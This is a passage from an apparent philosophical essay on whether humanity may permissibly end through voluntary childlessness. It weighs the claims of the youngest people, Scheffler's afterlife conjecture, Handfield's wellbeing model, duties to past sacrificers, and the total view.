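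Even with all this help, the minority may die out, because they are too few or because their children don't want families. The minority would be greatly disappointed, but an individualist could not say that anyone had wronged them.

### The youngest people alive

Whenever births stop, some people are too young to have agreed to it. Gheaus, in *The Chain of Love and Duty*, allows that ending humanity might wrong nobody if generations didn't overlap, but they do, because we all start life as children among adults.

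If births stop this year, last year's babies will still be able to have children in about twenty years, unless someone has made them infertile. If they are free to choose, they will be the last generation only if they also decide against having children. Older people take that choice away if they make the young infertile or let the community shrink so far that the young can't find partners. Such shrinkage is a real danger in a slow decline. If the last school has three pupils, those three are as badly placed as any tiny minority and have the same claim to help.

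Some people may not want children and yet need younger people to look after them. Gheaus, in *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?*, argues that we have a collective responsibility to have enough children to prevent the great harm that depopulation would cause. *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate* (Plackovic, 2022) discusses Gheaus's example of a country where everyone gets water from wells. Volunteers have always dug and maintained the wells for fair pay, but now nobody new wants the work. Unless people act together, everyone will die of thirst in twenty years, including some who are still children. It seems clear that the inhabitants must get some people to dig. If a shortage of young people would be as deadly as a shortage of well-diggers, they must also make sure that some people have children.

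An individualist can accept this duty, because it rests on the needs of people already alive, but she may still doubt that anyone should enforce it. Gheaus thinks states could legitimately offer incentives and perhaps use coercion, though with significant moral drawbacks. As Plackovic reads her, a requirement to bear children would become plausible only once machines could replace the womb. Plackovic goes further than Gheaus and argues that if a country may conscript a healthy man and send him to war to protect others, it is hard to see how the discomfort of a nine-month pregnancy could outweigh somebody's death from thirst.

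"Discomfort" is a poor description of a pregnancy that the state forces on a woman. Plackovic also points out that people can have duties that nobody may enforce. A bystander might have a duty to save a drowning man even if we may not push her into the water. The well-digger example supports such a duty better than it supports coercion.

The duty would also fall mainly on the young. A girl who is five today will be eighty-five in eighty years, and she will need carers aged about twenty-five to sixty. Those carers would have to be born between twenty and fifty-five years from now, so almost all their mothers would have to be women who are now twenty-five or younger, or not yet born. A baby born today to a forty-year-old would be about eighty by then, and could help only by having had children. The youngest people's claim to younger carers is therefore largely a claim against one another, which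 makes it weaker. They can more reasonably expect older people to save money and develop machines.

The antinatalist philosopher David Benatar rejects this way of justifying births. The blog post *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Continue the Human Race?* quotes him calling it a "procreative Ponzi scheme", because each generation has children to save itself from the fate of the final one, and those children then need children for the same reason. Births do pass the problem on, but a stable population needs only about as many children in each generation as in the last, while a Ponzi scheme collapses because it needs more and more investors. Delay can also do some good. If people build machines that can look after them before humanity ends, the last generation may suffer much less than it would today.

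Such machines would remove the claim to younger carers. Plackovic accepts that there is a duty to have children only if there is no other way to meet people's needs, and considers immigration and automation as alternatives. Immigration can't help when the whole world is short of young people. On automation, Plackovic replies that machines are still far from doing most jobs, and that somebody might have a strong complaint if a society's political and social institutions ended. From an individualist perspective, one such person could be enough to create the duty. Plackovic concedes that there is no duty to have children if machines do most of the work and nobody has such a complaint.

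An unwanted pregnancy would probably be at least as bad for one person as the closure of any institution would be for another. A professor who has devoted her life to a university would lose a great deal if no more students came, but hardly enough to oblige a stranger to have a baby.

Even with excellent care, the youngest people would have nobody younger to teach or leave things to, and a woman of ninety would hardly know anyone under ninety. Machines might be some company if they had minds. It isn't clear, though, that their elders would have wronged the youngest people by not preventing this loss. People already grow old without the nieces and nephews they would have loved, and their childless brothers and sisters haven't wronged them.

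### The condition an extinction must meet

An extinction passes the individualist test if nobody's objection to it could have been met without giving somebody else a stronger one. At a minimum, nobody may take away another person's ability to have children, including that of someone too young to agree. Everyone who wants children must be free to have them, with whatever help others can easily give. The last people must have carers, human or mechanical, and nobody may leave them in despair that others could have prevented without unreasonable sacrifice.

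This condition does not require everyone to accept the ending. An old man who mourns for humanity has an objection, but it isn't strong enough to justify requiring a woman he doesn't know to become pregnant. Acceptance isn't always enough either. The people whom the stranger secretly sterilised were all content for humanity to end, but he still wronged them.

The condition is nevertheless very demanding. If births stop at once, it has to hold for everyone now alive until the last of them dies, and in a slow decline it has to hold for dozens of generations. If even one person in a million badly wants children, that is 8,000 people today, all of whom must be free to have them and get help finding one another. Humanity won't end if they succeed and enough of their descendants want children too.

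## No more children can be born

In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), all humans have become infertile, and no child has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody is to blame, and nobody dies earlier than they otherwise would. People can still enjoy books, food, wine and the countryside. But suicide has become more common, some people lavish affection on dolls, and most have sunk into a listlessness that the main character compares to a disease. They are losing interest even in sex, so the British government opens pornography shops in case fertility returns.

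In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses James's world to argue that we depend heavily on people who do not exist yet. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die. His afterlife conjecture is that if people knew there would be no more births, they would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do, see less reason to do it, and care about it less.

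Scheffler first imagines that you will live a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Most people would be horrified, but perhaps only because their children and friends would die early. In the infertile world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, so any remaining dismay must have another source. Scheffler thinks much of it is concern about the absence of future people, whom nobody alive has met.

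The conjecture is easiest to believe about work that takes a long time. A cancer researcher can happily spend her career on a cure that may come fifty years after her death, but not if nobody will be alive then to need it. A novelist may write partly for readers she will never meet. Someone who teaches children old folk songs does so partly to keep the songs alive.

Scheffler suspects that the damage would spread to pleasures that seem complete in themselves, such as reading a novel or eating a good meal. He suggests that we think of these as parts of a good human life, and that perhaps we understand a human life as having a place in a long chain of generations, but his conjecture does not depend on this explanation. He allows that people would still want relief from severe pain and that friendship would keep much of its importance. A game of Monopoly could not lose its point in the same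 way, because its hotels never mattered outside the game.

Scheffler argues that people would be dismayed by more than having nobody to look after them in old age. He imagines robots that care for the last generation, and finds it incredible that people would then face humanity's end as calmly as they now face their own deaths. He seems right about most people now alive.

Another possible explanation is disappointment, since James's characters grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they would be the last would feel any better. He thinks they might lack confidence in their activities from the start. This is less convincing, because a girl who had always known might learn the cello instead of taking up cancer research, and so would have no research to lose. Whether she would feel that her life lacked something is an empirical question, which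 we can't answer from a novel.

### A loss to people who are alive

The victim in this argument is the living researcher whose work no longer has a point, not the children who are never conceived. Her interest in having successors is therefore a person-based ground for humanity to continue. Scheffler emphasises how much we depend on future people, although we usually think of them as depending on us.

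This interest may not extend very far into the future. In a Boston Review piece on Scheffler's book, the philosopher Mark Johnston reports that Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, in their commentaries on the lectures, point out that we have a self-regarding reason to prevent the end of humanity if it would ruin our own lives. Johnston adds that a few more generations might be enough to satisfy this reason. A novelist, for example, may hope for readers in a hundred years without caring whether she has any in a million years.

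*On becoming extinct* (Lenman, 2002) had already defended a similar view. According to the philosopher Toby Handfield in *A good exit*, Lenman compares the last generation to people who planned to have children and then discover that they can't. Infertility can frustrate some of a person's most cherished hopes. A generation that learns it will be the last suffers a similar loss, because many of its projects can succeed fully only if later people take them up. Lenman calls the resulting reasons "generation-centred" and accepts that other reasons can outweigh them. An infertile couple may have good lives and still miss the family they wanted, so his comparison doesn't require the whole world to despair.

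Under Finneron-Burns's contractualism, despair over lost projects is already a reason against extinction, but Scheffler is concerned with more than despair. Suppose an all-powerful being offers either to give humanity a future or to give us a drug that makes us falsely believe it has one. Both would cure our despair, but Scheffler thinks we would not regard them as equally good. We seem to think that what we do matters partly because other people will actually exist after us. If so, the researcher loses something even if she never learns that humanity is about to end.

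Scheffler points out that the conjecture directly supports only a claim about our attitudes, that things would matter less to us if we lost confidence in humanity's future. It does not show that those things would actually be less valuable. He finds it hard to deny that cancer research would be, but is less certain about intellectual work that has no practical aim.

### How much would keep its value?

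Johnston thinks ordinary life would keep much more of its value than James's novel suggests. He calls the joy of eating, conversation, sex, dancing and listening to stories self-standing, because it is a proper response to these activities whatever happens later. People would still have good reason to help anyone in distress. He thinks that even in the last days they might feel thankful for everything good that human lives had contained. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, also argues that value and meaning might survive in both of Scheffler's scenarios.

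Johnston also argues that a life can be worthwhile even if no worthwhile lives come after it. If every worthwhile life depended on later ones, the last people's lives would not be worthwhile, since humanity will end one day. Their parents' lives would then not be worthwhile either, and so on back to the first human beings. But many people have obviously had worthwhile lives. Johnston compares such dependence to a Ponzi scheme, because only an endless supply of new generations could prevent the collapse.

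This is a good argument against the claim that nobody can have a worthwhile life without successors, but it does not refute the weaker claim that successors make many lives better. Even if the last cancer researcher's work comes to nothing, her mother's research may still have cured people in the last generation. Johnston himself accepts that many long-term projects presuppose that humanity will continue for some time. Having no successors would probably be a serious loss for most people now alive, but much of the value of their lives would remain.

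### Weighing the loss against a long life

Handfield has a simple model of this loss. He divides humanity into *n* generations that do not overlap, and writes the wellbeing of generation *i* as

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *p* stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys by itself, and *s* for shared goods, which it gets when later generations take part in its projects. Only *s* depends on the number of generations, *n*, so without the subscripts the formula is *w* = *p* + *s*(*n*).

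Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 60, that having successors adds 25, and that having none adds nothing. A generation with successors then has a wellbeing of 85, while the last generation has 60, which is 25 lower.

Now suppose that a drug raises *p* to 600 but makes everyone who takes it infertile. If everyone takes it, they have no successors and a wellbeing of 600. If they refuse it and have children, their wellbeing is 85. Having both the drug and successors would give them 625, but the drug makes that impossible. For their own wellbeing, any such drug that raised *p* above 85 would be worth taking.

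Scheffler might object to adding the two kinds of goods together. If he is right that good meals and good books could lose some value in a world without a future, having no successors would reduce *p* as well as *s*. But the lack of successors would have to destroy about 86% of the drug-takers' private goods to bring them down to 85. That is hard to believe if friendship and relief from pain keep most of their importance.

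A very long life would also make successors less necessary. If the drug lets people live a thousand years, a researcher whose cure is fifty years away can find it herself. She will still approach the end eventually, and her last century may be rather like James's England, but she will have had nine centuries of ordinary life first.

Scheffler mentions a choice, suggested by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, that roughly tests how much successors matter to someone. You can die sooner and have humanity continue, or live to old age and have humanity end when you die. Many people would probably give up a few years for humanity's sake, but it would be surprising if many of them would give up 920 years.

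### When people choose the ending

The people in James's novel would have children if they could. In an essay for The Point, Scheffler considers a world in which everyone freely decides not to have any. He thinks many of these people would still regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe, because someone who doesn't want children herself may very much want other people to have them. He calls this concern a love of humanity. He says we must hope that enough people will want children even when they are prosperous, educated and equal, but he does not say that anyone would have a duty to have them.

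So the loss remains even if everyone has chosen to be childless. In Handfield's model, a generation can benefit itself by reproducing, but in reality the whole generation shares the benefit while parents bear most of the burden. Suppose bringing up two children would lower each parent's wellbeing by 10 units. If everyone did this, each person would have 75 units, compared with 60 as the last generation. But one couple's children cannot keep everybody's projects going. Each couple may leave it to others, like the people who all took the thousand-year treatment expecting others to have the children, and everyone may end up with 60.

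The contented people in the original scene, by contrast, do not want successors. Perhaps they play music, look after their gardens and see their friends, and none of them has started a project that needs another generation to finish it. If the value of having successors depends on wanting them or on having projects that need them, *s* is close to zero for these people, and they lose almost nothing by being last.

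These people may be mistaken about their own lives. Perhaps their music is worth less because nobody will come after them, and they lose 25 without noticing. But it is hard to see what would show this. The evidence that value depends on successors comes from how we expect to feel without them, and these people feel fine. Even if they have lost something, they gave it up freely. That may be a mistake, but it wrongs no one, just as a man wrongs no one by passing up a job he would have loved.

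A critic could instead say that they ought to love humanity and want it to continue. She would then have to explain why humanity is worth loving. She cannot appeal to their interest in having successors, because they have no such interest. If she appeals to the value of humanity itself, her objection now rests on a collective ground.

### Somebody has to be last

Even when people want successors, having them only passes the loss on to a later generation. Humanity will end eventually, if only because the stars will burn out, and whoever is alive then will have nobody to continue their work. Lenman argues that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no obvious difference when this happens, since it must happen sometime. With the same illustrative numbers, a history of three generations contains wellbeing of 85, 85 and 60, and a history of four contains 85, 85, 85 and 60. In both, only the last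 generation misses the 25 that successors would have added.

Handfield agrees that some generation must bear the loss, but points out an asymmetry. If the third generation has children, it goes from 60 to 85. The fourth generation gets only 60, but it would not have existed otherwise, so the decision has not made it worse off. The fourth generation then has the same reason to want a fifth. Postponing the end always benefits the generation that would have been last, and makes nobody worse off in the same way.

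Lenman and Handfield can both be right. Lenman compares whole histories from the outside and finds one disappointed generation in each. Handfield considers what the loss means to the people who face it, who would obviously prefer not to be the disappointed generation. An individualist has reason to adopt Handfield's perspective, because she evaluates acts by what they do to particular people. She can therefore accept that each generation in turn has a reason to postpone humanity's end, as long as its members want successors.

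The new generation must also have lives worth living. Suppose the next generation's private goods would be −50, because the world had become unbearably hot and food was running out. The present generation would still gain 25 by having children, but those children would be miserable. Handfield calls such a case a tragic conflict and thinks it is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough, because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable. He leaves open whether bringing people into such lives harms them. He suggests that if it does, humanity might even be morally required to end. An individualist would add that parents could not answer such a child's complaint by saying that somebody had to finish their work.

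### Could artificial minds take over the projects?

Handfield says that, for his purposes, the people who continue our culture need not belong to our biological species, but there must be some cultural continuity between us and them. If aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to achieve exactly what we had hoped our descendants would, it would do nothing for us. He treats cultural and biological extinction together because he assumes that no other species will continue our culture. If one could happen without the other, he thinks we should be concerned mainly about cultural extinction. He also suggests that the model could give successors more or less weight depending on how closely they are related to us.

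Artificial minds that humans had built and taught might be related to us closely enough. They could read our books, continue our research and argue about our philosophy. If their contribution were worth 80% of what human successors would provide, *s* would be 20, and the loss from being the last human generation would be 5 instead of 25. Finneron-Burns could accept this too, although she thinks humanity would have ended. Living people might lose little, whether or not their successors counted as humanity.

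An average like this hides large differences between people. A mathematician who leaves behind an unproved conjecture may be satisfied if an artificial mind proves it. A novelist needs readers, so she would care whether the machines can enjoy a novel or only store it. An oncologist gains nothing from machines that could cure cancer if no humans are left to get it.

Scheffler is more doubtful than Handfield. He imagines a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appearing on Earth as human beings die out, and thinks this might be some consolation but probably not as good as our own survival. He doubts we would feel at home in a future that belonged to such beings. He thinks having friends and family who will outlive us ordinarily makes the future seem like a party we had to leave early rather than "a gathering of strangers".

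Artificial successors could appear gradually, and Scheffler accepts that much would depend on how their history was related to ours. A woman who had worked with an artificial mind for thirty years might find it more familiar than a person born three centuries after her death. But Scheffler also thinks we want human beings to survive even though their values will change in ways we can't predict and sometimes wouldn't welcome. If he is right, artificial minds could not give us everything we want from the future, even if they carried on our culture faithfully.

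Successors can also make things worse for the people before them. In Handfield's model, *s* is negative if later generations commit terrible injustices or replace great works of art with kitsch. If artificial minds treated one another cruelly, using what we had taught them, *s* might be −10, and the last humans would do better to leave no successors. Handfield notes that a generation whose practices we found hateful might hardly count as our cultural descendants, in which case *s* might be closer to zero.

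The philosopher Derek Shiller has proposed that humanity should make way for artificial successors. People who cared mainly about their research or their music might not much mind. But a couple who had been looking forward to grandchildren would never have them, even if the machines continued the research and music well.

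## A wasted liver and a grandmother's savings

If people who never exist have no complaint, and the people alive are content to be the last, the only people who might have a complaint are the dead. Some of them gave up a great deal for people they would never meet. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that we would wrong these people by ending humanity, even if everyone alive agreed to it.

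Beard and Kaczmarek also tried to persuade contractualists that merely possible people have claims. The argument about the past doesn't need that premise, because the people with complaints have already lived. It is meant for people who accept the No Complainants Claim and therefore think a unanimous ending would be innocent.

### Two gifts

Jeff is very ill, through no fault of his own, and needs a new liver. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives Jeff part of his liver, which takes ten years off Michael's life. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months after the operation.

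Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, not just been foolish. If Jeff had died in a car crash after four months, Michael's ten years would have achieved just as little, but Michael would have had no reason to blame him, because Michael's complaint is about how Jeff treated the gift.

In the other analogy, a grandmother endures torture to protect the savings she means to leave to her grandchild. Suppose the grandchild gambles the money away in a weekend. The money was legally his, so he has robbed nobody, but it is natural to say he has wronged her. It hardly seems to matter whether she was still alive when he did it.

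Kaczmarek and Beard generalise from such cases in their Unfinished Business Account. Suppose that *p* makes a great sacrifice that goes beyond her duty, and reasonably judges that it will enable *q* to achieve a greater good. Then failing to promote the good that her sacrifice made possible wrongs *p*.

Each condition excludes some cases. A surgeon who does the work she is paid for acquires no claim over how her patients spend their lives, because she has not gone beyond her duty. A man who starves himself because he thinks it will bring better harvests makes a great sacrifice, but he acquires no claim either, because his judgement is not reasonable. The good must also be greater than what *p* gives up, so the account would not cover Michael if he gave up ten years of his life to give Jeff at most five. Kaczmarek and Beard now suspect that this last condition is too strict, because Michael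 may choose to give up more than Jeff gains, and Jeff could still wrong him by wasting the five years.

The same reasoning applies to human extinction. Some people have sacrificed their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, and much of the good they made possible will come about only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. If we end humanity, we make those sacrifices less worthwhile than they could have been, and so we wrong the people who made them. We would wrong them even if everyone alive agreed to end humanity, because the living can't waive someone else's complaint.

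This is a person-based reason for humanity to continue, and it covers what the rights of the living did not. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, a government that sterilised everyone would wrong the dead as well as the living, because there would be no later generations.

### How much the dead can ask

Kaczmarek and Beard put two limits on these obligations. First, nobody can oblige another person to make a greater sacrifice than she made herself. Second, our obligations to the past should determine what we do only if they broadly fit our long-term interests and our own idea of a good life.

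The limit on the size of the sacrifice settles the case of the thousand-year life. A soldier killed at twenty lost perhaps sixty years. Someone who refused the treatment to have children would lose 920, so the soldier could not oblige her to refuse it. This limit doesn't settle the ordinary case, because pregnancy and twenty years of bringing up a child are a smaller sacrifice than sixty years of life. The other limit matters more there, because a woman who has never wanted children would have to arrange much of her life around something that has no place in her idea of a good one.

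### Four objections

Most of our ancestors did not act for distant posterity. A farmer in 1300 who went hungry so that her children could eat was thinking of her children, and her sacrifice achieved its aim when they ate. Kaczmarek and Beard's claim covers only people who foresaw benefits to future generations and made grave sacrifices for them. There have certainly been some, and an individualist needs only one person with a complaint. But the objection then depends on an accident of history, because if nobody had ever made such a sacrifice, a unanimous decision to stop having children would wrong no one.

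Even those who did think of the future often wanted something specific. A soldier who died in 1944 may have wanted his grandchildren to grow up in a free country, and perhaps they did. Other people went to prison for giving women contraceptives, so that women could decide whether to have children. A woman who decides to have none is using the freedom they won for her, so it would be strange to tell her she is wasting their sacrifice.

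Another objection is that, on this view, people could put us in debt by giving us things we never asked for. If a stranger sells his house to pay for my flying lessons, I don't have to become a pilot. Finneron-Burns (2021) responds to Kaczmarek and Beard in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*. By their account, she imagines someone who gives his neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, but they renovate their kitchen instead. She says they have not betrayed his trust, since they never agreed to anything, and we can't have agreed to anything with our forebears either.

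Kaczmarek and Beard reply that trust doesn't require an agreement. The donor expected his neighbours to do what they ought to do, which was to make the most of his sacrifice. On their view, the neighbours do betray his trust, but they may be justified if they badly want a different life that they would have to give up for the college fund. The neighbours must take into account the moral reasons his sacrifice creates, not his wishes as such.

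They set wishes aside, which avoids the implication that we must restore an empire because somebody died for it. But Jeff could presumably have refused the operation, whereas nobody now alive could have declined to be born into a world that earlier people had protected. It is therefore easier to believe that Jeff took on a responsibility than that we did.

A woman might object more simply that her body is her own. Jeff could have honoured Michael's gift by staying sober. Suppose instead that Jeff could have lived another twenty years only by going through nine months of debilitating treatment. He might have been unwise to refuse, but it is much harder to say that he would have wronged Michael. Pregnancy is more like the treatment than like staying sober. Kaczmarek and Beard can accept this, because they think an obligation depends partly on how much it would burden the person who has it.

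The remaining objection is that the dead have no claims, because nothing we do now can hurt a soldier who died in 1944. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that we wrong past people by squandering their sacrifices, even though this is in no way worse for them. Similarly, if a son promises his dying mother that he will look after her dog, and has it put down an hour after her death, he seems to have wronged her as well as the dog. The complaint belongs to the mother who was alive when he made the promise.

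But the dead can have some claims without having this one. Suppose a woman leaves her house in trust for her grandchildren's children. If her grandchildren sell it and spend the money on themselves, they wrong her. If they simply have no children, they have not broken her trust, though she may have hoped they would have some. Similarly, people who burn libraries and poison rivers may wrong the dead who preserved them for posterity. It doesn't follow that people who look after the libraries and rivers but have no children also wrong the dead. To show that they do, Kaczmarek and Beard need to count future people's lives as part of the good we are failing to promote.

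### When a sacrifice has achieved enough

One of Finneron-Burns's two main criticisms is that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If Jeff must get everything he can out of Michael's liver, a single glass of wine might wrong Michael. If he only has to get back the ten years that Michael lost, he may start drinking after ten years. Similarly, someone who died to protect posterity might have a complaint unless humanity lasts as long as it can, or the sacrifice might have been made good centuries ago.

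Kaczmarek and Beard answer that they don't need the cut-off she is looking for. A sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and making it more worthwhile is always better. Whether we have an obligation to help depends on at least three things: how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well the obligation fits burdens we are inclined to bear anyway.

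This answer is sensible, and it keeps the account from implying absurdly demanding obligations. Suppose a firefighter dies rescuing a six-year-old girl, who grows up to teach the piano and dies childless at ninety. On a view that allows degrees, she could have made his death more worthwhile by having children, whose good lives he would also have made possible. But his sacrifice has already achieved a great deal, and having children would have been a heavy burden for her, so Kaczmarek and Beard need not say she was obliged to have them.

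The same considerations weaken the case for continuing humanity. The Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov are credited with averting the firing of nuclear weapons during false alarms. Their actions have already been worthwhile many times over, because billions of people have lived for decades without a nuclear war. If past success weakens the reason to do more, the officers would now have little reason to complain about humanity ending.

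Kaczmarek and Beard could reply that what matters is how much good is still to come, and that trillions of lives would make any past sacrifice vastly more worthwhile. But then one officer's complaint would count for as much as all those lives. Contractualists refuse to add up different people's claims, so they would have good reason to be suspicious if the same total were counted as one dead man's complaint. The limit on what the dead can ask helps here, because however many lives are at stake, the officer can't require anyone to give up more than he did.

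### Who receives the benefit?

Finneron-Burns also criticizes the argument for assuming, without support, that existence can benefit people and that such benefits are important. When Jeff drinks, he throws away years of his own life, but it is less obvious who misses out when humanity ends.

According to Kaczmarek and Beard, she considers whether the beneficiary might be humanity, which would gain a longer lifespan. She rejects this because it would make one person living for two billion years a better outcome than six billion people living together over the next five thousand years. Kaczmarek and Beard agree about the example, but reply with Frick's view that humanity's value lies in more than how long it lasts.

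They are more sympathetic to the other possibility, that the beneficiaries are the future people themselves. Finneron-Burns says that this begs the question against anyone who accepts the No Complainants Claim. They reply in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023) that someone can accept the claim and still think that a good life is good for the person who has it, as long as she denies that we wrong anyone by not creating that life. They claim only that losing these benefits can make earlier sacrifices less worthwhile, and that we should avoid the loss for the sake of the people who made those sacrifices.

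A promise works in a similar way. I have no duty to plant roses, but if I promise a dying friend that I will, I owe it to her, not to the roses. So it isn't circular to say that we owe it to the dead to create new lives, even though we don't owe it to the people who would live them. The analogy's weak point is that a promise binds me because I made it, while a stranger's sacrifice would have to bind me without my having agreed to anything.

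Kaczmarek and Beard also give two reasons for thinking that existence can be a benefit. One is the same comparison with wretched lives that they used to defend the claims of possible people. The reply that only a wretched person would exist to complain works less well here, because the person complaining is the one who made the sacrifice.

The other reason concerns gratitude. Many people now alive would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so they can't be grateful to Petrov for making them better off than they would otherwise have been. Yet their gratitude doesn't seem misplaced. This is suggestive, but their gratitude could have other explanations. A woman born in 1990 might be grateful on behalf of her parents, who could have died, or simply admire a man who took a risk for everybody. Kaczmarek and Beard consider the reply that averting a war was good without being good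 for anyone in particular, but don't find it appealing, though they say others might.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, finds Finneron-Burns's critique convincing and raises a further problem. He groups the view it targets with others that give humanity's survival some value in addition to the welfare of future people. Defenders of such views have to say how much bad welfare this additional value could outweigh. If every future life would be just barely not worth living, it would be grotesque to create those lives so that people in the past would not have died for nothing.

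Kaczmarek and Beard avoid that result, because they say that only future lives worth living can make past sacrifices worthwhile. Their view has more trouble with a mixed future. If slightly more than half of all future people would have bad lives, the good lives of the rest might still make a soldier's death more worthwhile. An individualist should say that this can't justify the bad lives, because the people who had to live them would have a stronger complaint than the soldier.

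### A story that stops too soon

The past might matter even if we owe nothing to the people who lived in it. In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) argued that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person then suffers. He did not think that the happiness of merely possible people gave us any reason to create them. He still wanted humanity to continue, because its history had been exciting and some of its long endeavours were incomplete, and he thought "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". He regarded this as a personal preference, not a principle that everyone else should accept.

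Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn Bennett's thought into a reason. His account is quite different from Kaczmarek and Beard's, despite the similar name. Knutzen is sceptical about duties to make past sacrifices worthwhile and sets them aside. He is interested in goal-directed projects that take many generations to complete.

His main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. By contrast, on the view of art he adopts for illustration, it can be valuable to go on making paintings, but painters aren't making progress towards a final painting. Scheffler is mostly concerned with preserving things people already value, whereas Knutzen thinks getting further with certain projects is valuable too. He compares these projects to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see.

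Knutzen thinks this value is separate from people's welfare. Suppose humanity could either last a very long time with little cultural progress or last a shorter time and reach its full potential. If people were equally well off on average in both futures, the longer one would contain more total welfare. He thinks we could still reasonably prefer the shorter one because it would be more meaningful.

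Knutzen considers the worry that an achievement doesn't matter apart from what it does for people. He imagines people forming a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, although nobody will ever see it and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. He agrees that this would be pointless, but argues that science differs because it aims at something worth having and people can find meaning in taking part. That is a fair reply while there are people to take part. But contented people who have lost interest in science don't find meaning in it, and if they have no children, nobody later will either.

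Humanity would also lose this reason to continue if it finished all its important projects, and would never have had it if it had not begun them. Knutzen accepts this, because he offers this reason as one explanation among several of why extinction would be bad.

On Knutzen's view, nobody is owed the completion of science. He calls its value impersonal because it doesn't matter which people make the progress or whether any particular person finds it meaningful. He also doesn't treat humanity as a being with moral status of its own. A runner can want her team to win without thinking the team is anything more than its members. If everyone stopped having children while physics was half finished, Knutzen could call it a great pity, but he could not name anyone they had wronged.

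A person can leave one kind of unfinished business without the other. Suppose an amateur mathematician enjoys working on a problem every Sunday and dies with the proof half done. Knutzen can say that it would be good for someone to finish it, but Kaczmarek and Beard can't say that we would wrong her by leaving it, because she made no sacrifice. A woman who dies while hiding a stranger's children from soldiers has made an enormous sacrifice but left no project of the kind Knutzen has in mind.

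### Someone who does not want a child

Suppose a woman of thirty-two has never wanted children. She knows that people died so that later generations could live, and she is grateful to them. If she and everyone else remain childless, some of their sacrifices will achieve less than they might have. At most, this puts her in the position of the neighbours with the new kitchen. The dead may have a complaint, but she has an adequate answer, because meeting it would require the use of her body and much of her adult life. A contractualist would therefore say she does nothing wrong.

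Knutzen's reason does not change this. He doesn't say how much weight it has, and a contractualist can't count it as anyone's objection. It hardly obliges a woman with no interest in physics to become pregnant so that other people can finish the subject.

Kaczmarek and Beard's conclusion that it would be wrong to end humanity even if everyone agreed is therefore too strong for a world in which nobody wants children. It is more plausible if people end humanity on a whim. Suppose everyone chooses to be sterilised as part of a worldwide party, although many would have enjoyed having families. They would throw away what earlier people suffered to protect and gain almost nothing by it, much like Jeff.

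The dead can also ask for things that require little sacrifice. People who don't want children could still help those who do, and they could avoid making the decision irreversible for everyone. A man who thought he would be about equally happy with or without children might have a real obligation to the past to have them, since he would give up little and make many earlier sacrifices more worthwhile. There would probably be many people like him among eight billion, though there are none in the imagined world where everyone is content without children.

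## Everyone welcomes the end

Even if nobody wants a child, some people may regret that humanity is ending. Vinding (2022) imagines a world without that regret in a thought experiment on the website of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation. Everyone in this world strongly prefers not to have children, and robots without feelings care for people in old age. People are at peace with humanity's end, prefer it to the alternative and think it is morally the best outcome, or at least the least bad. Nobody uses violence, and eventually the last person dies.

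Most of the complaints from the earlier cases don't apply here. These people don't want successors, so they hardly suffer the loss that Scheffler describes. The antinatalist David Benatar, quoted in Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018), thinks that the structures of society would gradually break down during a final generation's lifetime, but the robots prevent that. The dead might still object, so also suppose that nobody in the past made sacrifices for posterity. Then nobody has a complaint, and if the ending is still bad, its badness must be impersonal.

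Vinding designed the case as a control. Philosophers sometimes cite the horror of extinction as evidence that creating happy people is good, but readers may be reacting to the violence and thwarted hopes they usually imagine with it. If the peaceful version horrifies them much less, their horror at the usual version is poor evidence that creating happy people is good.

This is a fair test, except that Vinding also stipulates that everyone thinks the ending is morally best, which encourages the reader to defer to their judgment. But they could all be mistaken. If everyone in a village agreed that its medieval frescoes were worthless and painted over them, this would show that nobody there minded, but not that the frescoes had no value.

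### The loss of happy lives

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. If the eight billion people now alive have forty years left on average, they will live a total of 320 billion more years. If the population instead stayed at eight billion for a million years, people would live 8,000 trillion years, which is 25,000 times as many. So if most lives are good, the total view implies that the end of humanity would be an enormous loss, even if everyone welcomed it.

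A million years is a common benchmark because a typical mammalian species lasts about that long. Our World in Data subtracts the 200,000 years humans have already existed and assumes a population of 11 billion people who each live to 88, which gives 100 trillion future lives. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, also expects at least 100 trillion, even if humanity never leaves the Earth.

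These figures depend heavily on the chance that humanity will end in some other way. With a 10% risk of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last about another thousand years, and the expected total would fall to about 8 trillion years. If the risk were 1% per century, the total would be ten times as large.

In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Da Silva (2015) argues that large enough gains to the present generation could make up for the loss of future wellbeing. To make up for 8,000 trillion ordinary years of life, people with thousand-year lives would have to get a thousand times as much wellbeing from each year as we do. The people in Vinding's world avoid the burdens of parenthood and get the ending they want. These gains matter to them but are tiny by comparison.

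Narveson (1967) discusses another objection to the total view, that it gives us a duty to have children whenever they would be happy. He replies that the classical utilitarians Bentham and Mill were not trying to produce as much happiness as possible by whatever means, and he suspects that even the total view might partly avoid the objection. But if we ought to produce the best outcome, and each extra happy person makes the outcome better, it is hard to see how the total view could avoid it completely.

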